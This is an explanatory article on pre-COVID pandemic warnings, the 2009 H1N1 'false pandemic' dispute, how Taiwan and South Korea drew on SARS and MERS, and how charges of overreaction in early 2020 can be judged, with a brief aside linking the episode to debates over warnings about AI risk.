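# Pandemic warnings before COVID-19 and the charges of overreaction in early 2020

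## The basic terms and a timeline of early 2020

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan first noticed in December 2019. The virus that causes it, SARS-CoV-2, had reached most of the world's countries by the end of March 2020. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, estimates in its *World health statistics 2026* that about 22 million more people died between 2020 and 2023 than would have in normal years.

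For fifteen years before COVID-19, there had been warnings from scientists, official boards and government exercises that a fast-spreading respiratory disease was likely and that states were not ready for one. Yet from January to March 2020 many experts, columnists and politicians dismissed the concern, some calling it hysteria and others saying that ordinary flu was worse. This was a charge of overreaction, the claim that a warning, or the response to it, is out of proportion to the danger. People who write about the risks of advanced AI have since taken a strong interest in the episode, because they also warn of a harm that has not yet happened and are often accused of overreacting.

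In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, concluded that institutions had "failed to protect people from a devastating pandemic". The panel found that early responses lacked urgency and called February 2020 a "lost month", as Medical Xpress (2021) reported. The panel had fifteen months of hindsight, but a fair judgement of someone who spoke in February 2020 has to start from what that person could have known then.

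### From the Wuhan notice to the lockdowns

The first alert reached WHO indirectly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology for members of the US Congress, someone posted a machine translation of a Chinese media report to ProMED, an open online service for news of outbreaks. WHO's headquarters saw the post and told its China office to ask the government for confirmation. WHO's own accounts differ slightly. In the timeline it published in April (WHO 2020), WHO wrote that the Wuhan health commission had reported the cluster of cases. In the fuller list that replaced it, WHO wrote that its China office had picked up a statement from the commission's website.

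The China entries below follow the Congressional Research Service and the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. The WHO entries follow WHO's own lists, a summary by Channels TV (2021), and Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*.

- 30 December 2019: Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals "urgent notices" about atypical pneumonia, and the notices leak online.
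- 31 December: The commission makes its first public statement and gives the number of cases as 27.
- 1 January 2020: WHO puts itself on an emergency footing.
- 3 January: Police in Wuhan reprimand Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for spreading "false rumours" about a new virus.
- 4 January: WHO mentions the cluster on social media and adds that nobody has died.
- 5 January: WHO publishes its first formal outbreak notice.
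- 14 January: Chinese health officials warn of a major public health event on a closed conference call, while WHO states publicly that there is no clear evidence of spread between people.
- 20 January: China's president, Xi Jinping, and premier, Li Keqiang, issue instructions on the outbreak.
- 21 January: WHO announces that the virus does pass between people.
- 22 January: WHO convenes its Emergency Committee.
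- 23 January: The Chinese authorities lock down Wuhan, a city of about eleven million.
- 30 January: WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern.
- 23 February: Italy seals off eleven northern towns.
- 25 February: The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warns Americans to prepare for severe disruption to daily life.
- 9 March: Italy announces a national lockdown.
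- 11 March: WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, having counted about 118,000 cases and 4,300 deaths.
- 13 March: The United States declares a national emergency.
- 19 March: California becomes the first US state to order its residents to stay at home.
- 23 March: The United Kingdom locks down.
- 24 March: India orders a lockdown of more than 1.3 billion people.

The declaration of 30 January was the highest alert WHO could issue under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs such emergencies. WHO called the outbreak a pandemic 41 days later, and most Western governments did little in the meantime. The word "pandemic" got far more attention than the declaration, but it has no legal force under the treaty.

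### Measuring an epidemic

Much of the quarrel in those weeks was about two fatality rates. The case fatality rate is deaths divided by confirmed cases, and the infection fatality rate is deaths divided by all infections, detected or not. If 1,000 people catch a virus, 200 of them test positive and 10 die, the case fatality rate is 5% and the infection fatality rate is 1%.

Early in an epidemic, only the case fatality rate is easy to compute, and two errors push it in opposite directions. One makes the disease look deadlier than it is, because many mild cases are never confirmed. People with a cough often stay at home, and doctors who do see them may not suspect a new disease. *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)*, a paper dated 21 February 2020, calls confirmed cases "only the tip of the iceberg" and describes a way to estimate the rest. Japan flew 565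 of its residents home from Wuhan, and doctors interviewed all of them on arrival, whether or not they felt ill. Infections among the passengers therefore offered a rough check on how many infections the official count in Wuhan was missing.

The other error comes from delay. Two to three weeks can pass between a patient's first symptoms and the outcome, according to *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*, so when cases are growing fast, most patients in the count have neither died nor recovered. Suppose 2% of confirmed patients die, always three weeks after confirmation, and total confirmed cases double every week. Deaths so far then come from a group one eighth the size of today's total, and the crude rate is 0.25%. Epidemiologists already knew of this effect from SARS, a related coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, and from the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic.

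Both errors contributed to wide variation in the published figures. *Estimating Risk for Death from Coronavirus Disease, China, January–February 2020* put the case fatality rate up to 11 February as high as 12% at the centre of the epidemic and at about 1% in less affected parts of China. The calculation relied on the delay from hospital admission to death in just 33 patients, and the paper warned that missed mild cases might have raised the result. Reported rates in different countries later ranged from 1% to about 15%, which *SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) by the numbers* attributes partly to differences in age, smoking and hospital capacity. In February 2020, readers could find both alarming and reassuring figures in respectable work. The same errors affected comparisons with seasonal flu.

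How many people a disease kills also depends on how far it spreads. The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. At a value of 2, ten people infect twenty, who infect forty, while at 0.5, ten people infect five and the outbreak dies out. The number falls when people keep apart or become immune, which is why isolation and lockdowns can work.

Doubling time is how long cases or deaths take to double during exponential growth. If deaths stand at 100 and double every three days, they reach 3,200 after fifteen days. If each round of infection takes *g* days and the reproduction number is *R*, the doubling time is roughly *g* × ln 2 / ln *R*, so a virus with *R* = 2.5 and five-day rounds doubles in just under four days. Because deaths trail infections by weeks, a low early death count is very weak evidence that the danger is small.

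Excess deaths are deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal years. A country that expects 10,000 deaths in April and records 13,000 has 3,000 excess deaths, or 30% more than expected. The measure does not depend on testing, and it includes people who died because hospitals were full as well as those the virus killed. It cannot be used to judge an epidemic in its first weeks, because death records arrive late, but it is the best available measure of the eventual toll.

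### The toll

WHO estimates 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023 (range 20.6 to 23.6 million). Governments reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths over the same years, so the official count included roughly one in three of the excess deaths. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths (range 9.6 to 11.1 million) and total deaths 17.9% above the expected level. Global life expectancy fell from 73 years in 2019 to 71 in 2021. Nearly two thirds of the excess deaths were among people aged 65 and over.

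These are modelled figures. Fewer than half of lower middle-income countries had reasonably complete death records for the period, and no low-income country did, so statisticians had to infer the total for much of the world from past trends and other indicators. Separate estimates are nonetheless close. An earlier WHO estimate for 2020 and 2021, reported by UN News, was 14.9 million, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates deaths by cause, gives a total of 15.9 million for the same two years, with 5.89 million (5.48 to 6.44 million) in 2020 and 9.97 million (9.26 to 10.9 million) in 2021.

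Excess deaths alone do not distinguish people killed by the virus from people who died of the disruption around it, part of which came from the measures against the virus. WHO attributes the gap between its total and the reported deaths to both indirect deaths and poor counting. It thinks strained health care explains much of the gap in 2021, and that after 2022, when many countries stopped widespread testing, the gap came increasingly from unrecorded COVID-19 deaths.

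The toll also varied widely between countries. Seven countries and territories, including Japan, New Zealand and Taiwan, had fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021 combined. Six of the seven are islands, which can close their borders more easily, so good policy explains only part of their record.

### What a charge of overreaction can mean

Long before 2020, political scientists called exaggerated warnings "threat inflation". The term came into wide use after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the US government had justified by weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gave four signs of it, any one of which is enough: claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would accept as plausible, worst-case assumptions on several largely unrelated questions, a double standard for evidence that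 favours the alarming reading, and circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from its hostile intentions and its intentions from the weapons. Kaufmann distinguishes this from ordinary caution, which leans towards the worse reading but stays within the range of real doubt.

*American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) defines threat inflation more briefly, as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat beyond the scope and urgency that "a disinterested analysis would justify". Thrall and Cramer admit that several of their contributors find this definition imperfect. One objection, from the realist school of international relations, is that nobody can tell at the time which estimates are implausible. On this view, leaders facing uncertainty focus on the worst case, and they seem to have exaggerated only once the facts are known.

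This objection is strong for February 2020, when careful estimates of the case fatality rate in China ran from 1% to 12%. It is hard to accuse anyone of inflating the threat for quoting a number in that range. A claim should therefore be judged against the evidence available when it was made. A false alarm, which is a warning of harm that does not come, may have been reasonable when someone raised it. In a miss, the opposite error, harm comes after warnings were absent or dismissed, and whether the people who dismissed them were careless also depends on the evidence they had. The literature on threat inflation also covers misses. A chapter on American foreign policy from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, tries to explain both why reactions to new threats are often slow and why fears outlast the dangers that prompted them.

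Threat inflation is only one of the things people meant when they complained of overreaction to the coronavirus. Some meant that scientists or the press overstated the danger. That is a claim about the virus, and better figures for its fatality rate and spread can settle it.

Others meant that the public was too frightened. A person can accept every official estimate and still hold this view, for instance by thinking the virus is grave but objecting to shoppers buying up masks that hospitals need. The relevant evidence is how much risk people believe they face and what they do about it. Thrall and Cramer also treat public fear as a separate step. In some psychological accounts they describe, the biases that lead officials to misjudge a threat also make the public overreact to some threats and listen most readily to elites who stress the worst case.

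The remaining complaint is that the response costs too much. Kaufmann separates this from exaggerating the threat, noting that the Bush administration exaggerated the danger from Iraq and, as a distinct failing, dismissed the likely costs of war. The political scientist John Mueller, writing in Cato Unbound (2006), likewise distinguishes between "massive extrapolation" from a single shock and the urge to lash out without weighing the alternatives, including leaving the threat alone. The complaint about costs is the hardest of these to settle, because the benefit of a school closure or a lockdown is the deaths it prevents, and estimating those takes a model of what people would have done without it.

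In early 2020 people moved from one complaint to another, often within a paragraph, and answering one does not answer the others. A death toll of 22.1 million refutes the claim that the virus posed no unusual danger, but it does not settle whether any particular closure was justified or how much governments should do before good data arrive. The last question became a dispute of its own in March 2020.

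## What earlier outbreaks taught: swine flu in Europe, SARS and MERS in East Asia

In 2009, governments had to decide how much to do about a new flu virus before they had good data. The virus, H1N1, was spreading from Mexico. It descended from animal flu viruses, and most people called it swine flu. Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a report for the Council of Europe, counted nine countries with infections on 29 April, 74 countries and territories on 11 June and 120 on 1 July. Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, convened a panel of outside experts, the Emergency Committee, on 25 April. On 11 June she raised the alert to Phase 6, the top of WHO's scale, and announced a pandemic.

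The early medical evidence was alarming. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of the committee that reviewed WHO's conduct, collects it. Of 899 patients admitted to Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of them died. Many were young. In August a council of scientists advising the US president published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The British Department of Health presented 65,000 deaths as a worst case, though Flynn describes the figure as what the department expected.

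Planners had also spent a decade preparing for a different virus, H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. H1N1 crossed several borders within days, but the great majority of patients never needed hospital care.

By January 2010 the United Kingdom had recorded 360 deaths, and the department had cut its forecast to 1,000. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine. It cancelled 50 million, vaccinated 5.7 million people by March, and still had 25 million doses that would expire at the end of the year, at a cost of €365 million. Poland had not bought a large stock, because its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, refused the manufacturers' prices and their demand that the state accept liability for side effects. Many Europeans now thought Poland had acted more sensibly.

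### The charge of a "false pandemic"

The political attack began with Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and Social Democrat who sat in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national parliamentarians from 47 countries that is separate from the European Union. In December 2009, *Faked Pandemics* (Wodarg, Aburto Baselga and colleagues, 2009), a motion less than a page long, called for an investigation. It states as fact that drug companies had "influenced scientists and official agencies" to alarm governments and sell patented drugs and vaccines. It treats the bird flu scare of 2005 and 2006 as part of the same campaign.

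Wodarg went further in public, calling the episode "one of the greatest medicine scandals of the century", according to PharmaTimes' *EU to probe pharma over "false pandemic"*. At a hearing on 26 January 2010, covered in IP-Watch's *Under Scrutiny, WHO, Pharma Attempt to Explain "Dangerous Nonsense" of Pandemic* (2010), he said it was widely known as early as April 2009 that the virus posed no genuine threat. That claim is hard to reconcile with the record, because the Mexican patients were falling ill in April and May and nobody yet knew how many mild cases there were. In early 2020 Wodarg dismissed the alarm over the coronavirus in much the same terms.

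The Assembly gave the inquiry to Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP who had signed Wodarg's motion. PharmTech's *WHO May Have Overrated H1N1 Pandemic* reported that Flynn called H1N1 "a pandemic that never really was" when he presented his findings in June 2010. His written conclusions were more careful than that phrase and much more careful than the motion. He wrote that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger, that governments had wasted large sums and frightened people without cause, and that secrecy had "generated concerns" about the industry's influence. He did not show that any company had bought a decision. The Assembly adopted his resolution on 24 June (PACE, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, 2010).

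One of Flynn's complaints was about the word "pandemic". Until early May 2009, WHO's website described a flu pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then changed the description to say that a pandemic could be mild or severe, and five weeks later it declared one. Wodarg argued that WHO could not have declared a pandemic without this change. A WHO spokeswoman said the old wording had been an error.

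The other main complaint was about money. Several governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers, mostly after the bird flu scare, and these took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Advice to WHO on the declaration therefore affected very large vaccine sales, and WHO kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret.

*WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) pressed this point three days before Flynn's report came out. It was a joint investigation by the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, and its firmest findings concern guidance that WHO published in 2004. The guidance told countries that wanted antiviral drugs for a pandemic to stockpile them in advance, and many did. Fred Hayden, who wrote the annex on antivirals, confirmed to the journalists that Roche, the maker of the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him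 for lectures and consultancy at the time. The annexes on vaccines and on pandemic flu in general were written by two other people who had also received money from drug makers. Both had declared it in medical journals, but WHO printed no such notice with its guidance and refused the journalists' request for the declaration forms.

Cohen and Carter had less evidence of conflicts of interest on the Emergency Committee itself. They identified three of its sixteen members, only one of whom had a personal payment to report: $3,000 in speaker's fees from GlaxoSmithKline, a vaccine maker, in 2009. People who warn about AI now face a similar charge of self-interest, and in both cases it is much easier to show that someone stood to gain than to show that this influenced the decision.

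### WHO's defence and the Fineberg review

In *WHO Director-General replies to the BMJ* (2010), Chan wrote that commercial interests had "not for one second" entered her decisions. She said WHO had withheld the experts' names to shield them from commercial pressure and would release them when the committee finished its work. She noted that on the day she declared the pandemic, she had told the public that deaths were few and that she expected no sudden jump in severe cases. On the definition, she replied that WHO had completed the new plan in February 2009, after two years of consultation and before anyone knew of the virus. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* (2010), WHO did regret not having listed the advisers' industry ties with the older guidance in 2004.

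The fullest examination came from a committee under Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, which reported in 2011. It interviewed WHO's staff, advisers and critics and people from industry, and read WHO's internal documents. It found no evidence of malfeasance and no attempt by companies to influence WHO. The committee wrote that WHO had held back from declaring Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading through communities in several regions. Flynn's own report supports this, since he records that China, Britain, Japan and a dozen other countries had urged WHO to be very cautious about declaring a pandemic.

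Cohen and Carter had doubted beforehand that this review would be independent. Thirteen of its 29 members came from the same roster of experts as the Emergency Committee, and one was that committee's chairman, John Mackenzie, who resigned from the review before it finished. The overlap is a fair reason to trust the review somewhat less, but it searched the internal papers and found nothing, which is still better evidence than a suspicion formed without seeing them.

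The review criticized WHO on other points. It found that WHO had always officially defined a pandemic by how far a disease spreads, and that the phrase about enormous numbers of deaths came from an online document inconsistent with that definition. WHO invited suspicion by changing the document without notice or explanation. The reviewers also faulted WHO's secrecy about its advisers, its weak rules on conflicts of interest and its lack of any consistent measure of severity. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser to it had declared possible conflicts, but WHO published these declarations only when it declared the pandemic over, in August 2010.

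Two arguments defend the decisions of May and June 2009 against the charge of overreaction. Fineberg's committee held that "reasonable criticism can be based only on what was known at the time", and the pandemic's severity stayed very uncertain through the middle of the year, well after countries had to order vaccine. Keiji Fukuda, Chan's adviser on pandemic flu, had argued that a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine is better than a severe one with too little.

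WHO's position was harder to defend by the autumn of 2009. Klaus Stöhr, who had run WHO's pandemic preparations until 2007, said WHO had failed over the summer to learn from the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was already under way. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who studies how people understand risk, criticised WHO for keeping to an estimate of two billion cases even after Australia and New Zealand found only one or two infections per thousand people. His comparison is probably unfair, because the lower figure looks like a count of confirmed cases and the higher one was a guess at all infections. His broader criticism, that WHO had not told the public how uncertain its estimate was, is close to what Fineberg's committee concluded about severity.

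Fineberg had earlier studied the false alarm of February 1976, when a swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole American population, and about 45 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped the programme in December. The virus never spread beyond the base, and the vaccine caused a small number of cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse. Flynn quotes Fineberg's 1978 conclusion that expert panels "tend toward 'group think' and over-selling", and that competent outsiders should check their reasoning. The 1976 programme became the standard American example of officials acting on thin evidence of a pandemic, while for Europeans the standard example became the 2009 swine flu.

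### Counting the dead of 2009

Flynn's case relied on the death count, which was about 18,000 when he wrote. WHO's final count of 18,449 included only people whose infection a laboratory had confirmed. Doctors do not test everyone who dies of flu, some victims no longer have detectable virus when they die, and many death certificates list only the heart attack or bacterial pneumonia that flu triggered.

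Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, used death records instead. They had weekly or monthly data from 20 countries, with about 35% of the world's population. They measured how much deaths from respiratory disease rose and fell with the number of positive H1N1 tests, after adjusting for season and long-term trends, then projected the result to other countries using ten characteristics, including income, age structure and the number of doctors. CDC (2012) described an earlier estimate by a CDC-led team. Without death records for 2009, that team combined infection rates with fatality rates from wealthier countries, adjusted for poorer ones. Its central estimate was more than 284,000 deaths, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC estimate of global H1N1 pandemic deaths* (2012).

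| What the figure covers | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Laboratory-confirmed H1N1 deaths that WHO had received by August 2010 | 18,449 |
| Respiratory deaths from H1N1, April to December 2009 (Simonsen and colleagues) | 123,000 to 203,000 |
| Respiratory and cardiovascular deaths from H1N1, first twelve months (CDC) | 151,700 to 575,400 |
| Respiratory deaths from flu in an average season before 2009 (Simonsen and colleagues) | 148,000 to 249,000 |

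The two estimates used different methods and their ranges overlap, which is some reason to trust them. But WHO paid for the study by Simonsen and colleagues, and both estimates came from the circle of agencies whose response was under attack. The projections are also weakest for WHO's South-East Asia region, where the toll may have been highest. Simonsen's team estimated 36,000 to 73,000 deaths there, more than in any other region, without death records from any of its countries.

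On these figures, the pandemic killed about as many people as ordinary flu does in a year, and far fewer than the million who died in the 1968 flu pandemic. But between 62% and 85% of its victims were under 65, compared with 19% in a normal flu season, and the CDC team estimated that they lost three times as many years of life as the same number of ordinary flu victims would have.

The Assembly that condemned the alarm represented Europe, where H1N1 was mildest. Spain, France and Germany averaged 0.3 respiratory deaths per 100,000 people, while Argentina and Mexico had about 5. The vaccine arrived too late to account for Europe's low death rate in 2009. WHO was right about H1N1's spread, but the alarm about its severity proved false.

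### What SARS and MERS changed in Taiwan and South Korea

East Asia's recent experience had been worse. SARS infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed almost 800. In Taiwan it spread through hospitals, and in April 2003 the authorities sealed one in Taipei with about a thousand staff, patients and visitors inside. Taiwan later strengthened its infectious disease law, including its quarantine powers, and in 2004 opened a National Health Command Center to coordinate the responsible agencies.

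South Korea had three probable SARS cases and no deaths. It learned instead from a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, which circulates in the Middle East. One man brought the virus home in May and visited several clinics and hospitals before anyone diagnosed him. The outbreak infected 186 people, nearly all of them in hospitals, and killed 38. The government quarantined close to 17,000 people and lost much of the public's trust by refusing for weeks to name the affected hospitals. Parliament then amended the law to require health officials to publish the movements of infected people and to let them trace those people through phone, card and camera records. Most Koreans accepted this serious intrusion on privacy in 2020. The government also created a fast route for approving new diagnostic tests in an emergency.

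Both countries used these powers within weeks of the first news from Wuhan. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) lists Taiwan's measures by date.

- 31 December 2019: Officials board direct flights from Wuhan and check passengers for fever and signs of pneumonia.
- 5 January 2020: Doctors must report anyone with fever or respiratory symptoms who has been in Wuhan in the past fourteen days.
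- 20 January: The government activates its epidemic command centre, a day before the first confirmed case.
- 24 January: Taiwan bans the export of surgical masks.
- 27 January: Officials link the health insurance database to immigration records, so that a doctor who opens a patient's file sees where the patient has travelled.
- 6 February: Mask rationing begins, and Taiwan bars residents of mainland China.

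Taiwan's command centre carried out 124 measures in about five weeks, according to Stanford FSI's *How Taiwan Used Big Data, Transparency and a Central Command*. At the end of February Taiwan had about 40 confirmed cases and one death.

South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January, in a woman who had flown in from Wuhan. A week later health officials met test manufacturers at Seoul's main railway station, asked them to develop a test immediately and promised quick approval. The regulator approved the first commercial kit on 4 February, when the country had fewer than twenty cases. The early approval mattered after 18 February, when officials identified a patient in the city of Daegu who belonged to a large religious congregation and then found that the infection had spread widely among its members. New cases peaked at 909 on 29 February. By then Korean laboratories could test more than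 10,000 people a day, and some clinics took samples from drivers in their cars. Daily cases fell below 100 by the middle of March without a national lockdown. By the end of 2020 South Korea, with 52 million people, had recorded fewer than 1,000 deaths, and Taiwan had recorded seven.

### Did harmless alarms dull the American response?

A year after the Wuhan outbreak began, American specialists told KFF Health News why so many of them had misjudged it (*Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late*). Amesh Adalja, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said the United States had come through SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola, Zika and two strains of bird flu lightly in twenty years. This had given Americans a "false sense of security", he said, while Taiwan and South Korea had learned to test, trace and isolate quickly. Lawrence Gostin, a Georgetown University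 professor of health law who admitted to underestimating the virus at first, recalled "a lot of fire alarms with no fire". Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist who was advising President-elect Joe Biden, said experts had hesitated to call this the big one "for fear of seeming alarmist".

In Adalja's explanation the country mistook luck for safety, and in Gostin's the audience had stopped listening. In Gounder's, the experts may have been worried enough but kept quiet to protect their reputations. There was also a more respectable reason for experts not to raise the alarm. Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins who was worried from the beginning, noted that most small outbreaks abroad never become global threats. On that view, an expert who expected this one to fade was judging by the correct average. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist,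 called the comparison with SARS and MERS "a reasonable assumption" for January and said health officials lose credibility if they treat every new germ as a national disaster.

All of this testimony came after the fact, from a profession with a reason to prefer an explanation that applied to many others too. The explanation also doesn't fully account for Taiwan and South Korea. Both had lived through most of the same false alarms, including H1N1, which reached nearly every country. If false alarms alone dulled a country's reactions, theirs should have been dull too, but they had also been through a recent disaster at home.

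Geography explains some of the difference, since Taiwan is an island and South Korea, whose only land border is closed, is in effect one too. But Wang and colleagues note that Taiwan lies 81 miles from the Chinese mainland, that 850,000 of its 23 million citizens lived on the mainland, and that 2.71 million mainland visitors came in 2019. Observers had expected Taiwan to have the second-highest number of cases in the world. Britain is also an island, and it did badly. South Korea barred travellers from the province around Wuhan but not from the rest of China.

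New Zealand had one probable case of SARS and Japan had none, yet both had fewer deaths than expected over 2020 and 2021, so a country could do well without much experience of SARS. In Canada, SARS killed 44 people, most of them in and around Toronto, and the government founded the Public Health Agency of Canada in response. That agency still rated the risk to Canadians as low until the middle of March 2020. A past outbreak seems to help much more when it leaves a government with powers and test makers it can call on within a week than when it leaves only an agency and the memory of the outbreak.

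A rival explanation for the American misjudgement is that experts were paying attention but expected the new coronavirus to spread like SARS or MERS. People with those diseases become infectious only once they have symptoms, so hospitals can isolate them in time. Several of the specialists in the KFF account said they would have pushed for a stronger response had they known how easily people without symptoms passed on the new virus. But Taiwan and South Korea had learned from the same two diseases and still reacted strongly, perhaps because their officials had seen how much damage even a containable virus can do.

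Studies of false alarms mostly concern storms, and their findings are mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, questioned residents of the South Carolina coast, where officials had urged evacuation for two hurricanes in 1996 that both came ashore in North Carolina instead. The first false alarm had little effect on whether people left for the second. In a laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, volunteers followed a forecasting aid less when it gave many false alarms, but small changes in the rate had no clear effect. False alarms therefore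 probably do make people less responsive to warnings, but by less than the story of the boy who cried wolf implies. These findings about the public's response to familiar weather may not apply to specialists judging a virus that none of them had seen before.

Flynn expected the effect in Europe, writing that the loss of trust after 2009 might "prove disastrous" when a more severe disease came. WHO's response times give the idea only modest support. In 2009 Chan declared an international emergency on the day her Emergency Committee first met, and she used the word "pandemic" 47 days later. In 2020 the committee could not agree when it first met, and the declaration took another eight days. WHO then used the word "pandemic" 41 days after the declaration, if anything slightly faster than in 2009, even though the word had caused it so much trouble.

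## A World at Risk and the warnings of 2005 to 2019

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* came out in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed an unusual pneumonia. WHO and the World Bank had created the Board in May 2018, after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, to check whether governments were preparing for health emergencies. Its fifteen members served as individuals, but many ran parts of the system they were judging. Gro Harlem Brundtland, one of the two chairs, had led WHO during SARS. Anthony Fauci was a member, as was George Gao, head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention. Senior health officials from both the United States and China, which would soon blame each other for the pandemic, had therefore endorsed a statement that the world was not prepared for one.

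The Board most feared "a rapidly moving, highly lethal pandemic of a respiratory pathogen". It thought such a disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and cost nearly 5% of the world's economy, because droplets infect many people quickly and a traveller can reach any place on Earth in under 36 hours. The pathogen might come from nature, a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack. Most national health systems could not handle a large influx of patients, and for respiratory diseases other than flu there had been very little progress on drugs or vaccines.

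The Board made seven requests:

- Heads of government should meet their duties under the International Health Regulations and pay for preparedness out of regular budgets.
- The G7, the G20 and other groups of states should check each year whether their members had kept their promises.
- Every country should appoint a senior coordinator and hold regular exercises.
- Donors and governments should invest in new vaccines, spare manufacturing capacity, broad-spectrum antivirals and non-pharmaceutical measures, and countries should share the genome of any new pathogen at once.
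- The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank should include epidemics in their assessments of economic risk.
- Donors should give more to the poorest countries and to WHO's emergency fund.
- The United Nations should settle who leads in a crisis, and WHO should create a level of alert below a full international emergency.

The Board wanted measurable progress on all of these by September 2020, the month when the official count of COVID-19 deaths passed one million. It estimated that acceptable preparedness would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, yet no national action plan was fully funded. It blamed a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend after a scare and then lose interest.

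The Board's request about vaccines proved the most useful. It hoped that factories would one day start making vaccines, including nucleic acid vaccines, within days of receiving a new genome. A background paper for the Board by Nuzzo, Mullen and colleagues (2019), of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called RNA and DNA vaccines highly promising, although no regulator had yet licensed one. Britain authorised an RNA vaccine against COVID-19 in December 2020.

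The same paper's advice on borders has held up less well. It predicted that politicians would impose travel restrictions and quarantine for social or political reasons, and it recommended that WHO oppose measures that lacked good evidence. Taiwan and New Zealand, which both did well against COVID-19, closed their borders early.

### Where the 50 to 80 million came from

The Board cited Nuzzo's paper and an earlier study for its death toll. In the earlier study, *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) calculated how many more people than usual had died in countries with good death records from 1918 to 1920, during the worst flu pandemic on record. The rates differed more than thirtyfold between countries, and income explained much of the difference. They then fitted a regression of excess deaths on income per head and latitude, and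 used it to estimate that a similar pandemic in 2004 would have killed 62 million people (range 51 to 81 million), 96% of them in developing countries. They described this as a plausible upper bound.

The Board misleadingly suggested that 50 to 80 million people could die because the population is now four times larger than in 1918 and travel is faster. By the Board's own numbers, the 1918 flu killed up to 2.8% of humanity, which would be more than 200 million people in 2019. The estimate is much lower because Murray's team assumed that higher incomes protect people. The team did not include travel speed in the calculation. Newspapers also confused the length of a journey with the length of a pandemic. Vavra (2019) wrote in *World unprepared for global pandemic that could wipe out 80 million people* that the deaths could come "in less than 36 hours".

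In Kaufmann's terms, the warning is closer to ordinary caution than to threat inflation. The Board's foreword called a near-worst case a "very real threat" without using the words "upper bound". But the figure came from a careful study, and some experts thought parts of it were too low. CIDRAP reported that Neil Ferguson, a British epidemiologist, considered the predicted toll in rich countries perhaps rather optimistic. COVID-19's 22.1 million excess deaths were under half the Board's lower figure and about 0.28% of the world's population, a tenth of the 1918 rate.

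### The line of warnings

The 2006 study was part of an earlier wave of alarm. By May 2005, H5N1 bird flu had killed at least 52 people in Asia in 17 months, and Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, wrote about it in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. CIDRAP's *Osterholm says world isn't ready for flu pandemic* (2005), from the news service of his own research centre, reports his warning that the virus could kill 1.7 million Americans and 180 to 360 million people worldwide if it began to spread easily. The worldwide figure matches the usual estimate for 1918, 50 to 100 million deaths, scaled up for population growth with no allowance for better medicine.

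Osterholm got the virus and the death toll wrong but was right about much else. He foresaw sharp cuts in travel, an economic standstill, a shortage of ventilators and a wait of at least six months for a vaccine, and he asked for detailed plans for getting through 12 to 24 months. He also told CIDRAP that nobody knew whether H5N1 would cause the pandemic. In slides for a talk, *H5N1 Infection; A Harbinger of Things to Come?*, he listed the reasons people gave for ignoring him, including "scaremongers who were wrong before" and "Y2K, Swine flu and Iraq".

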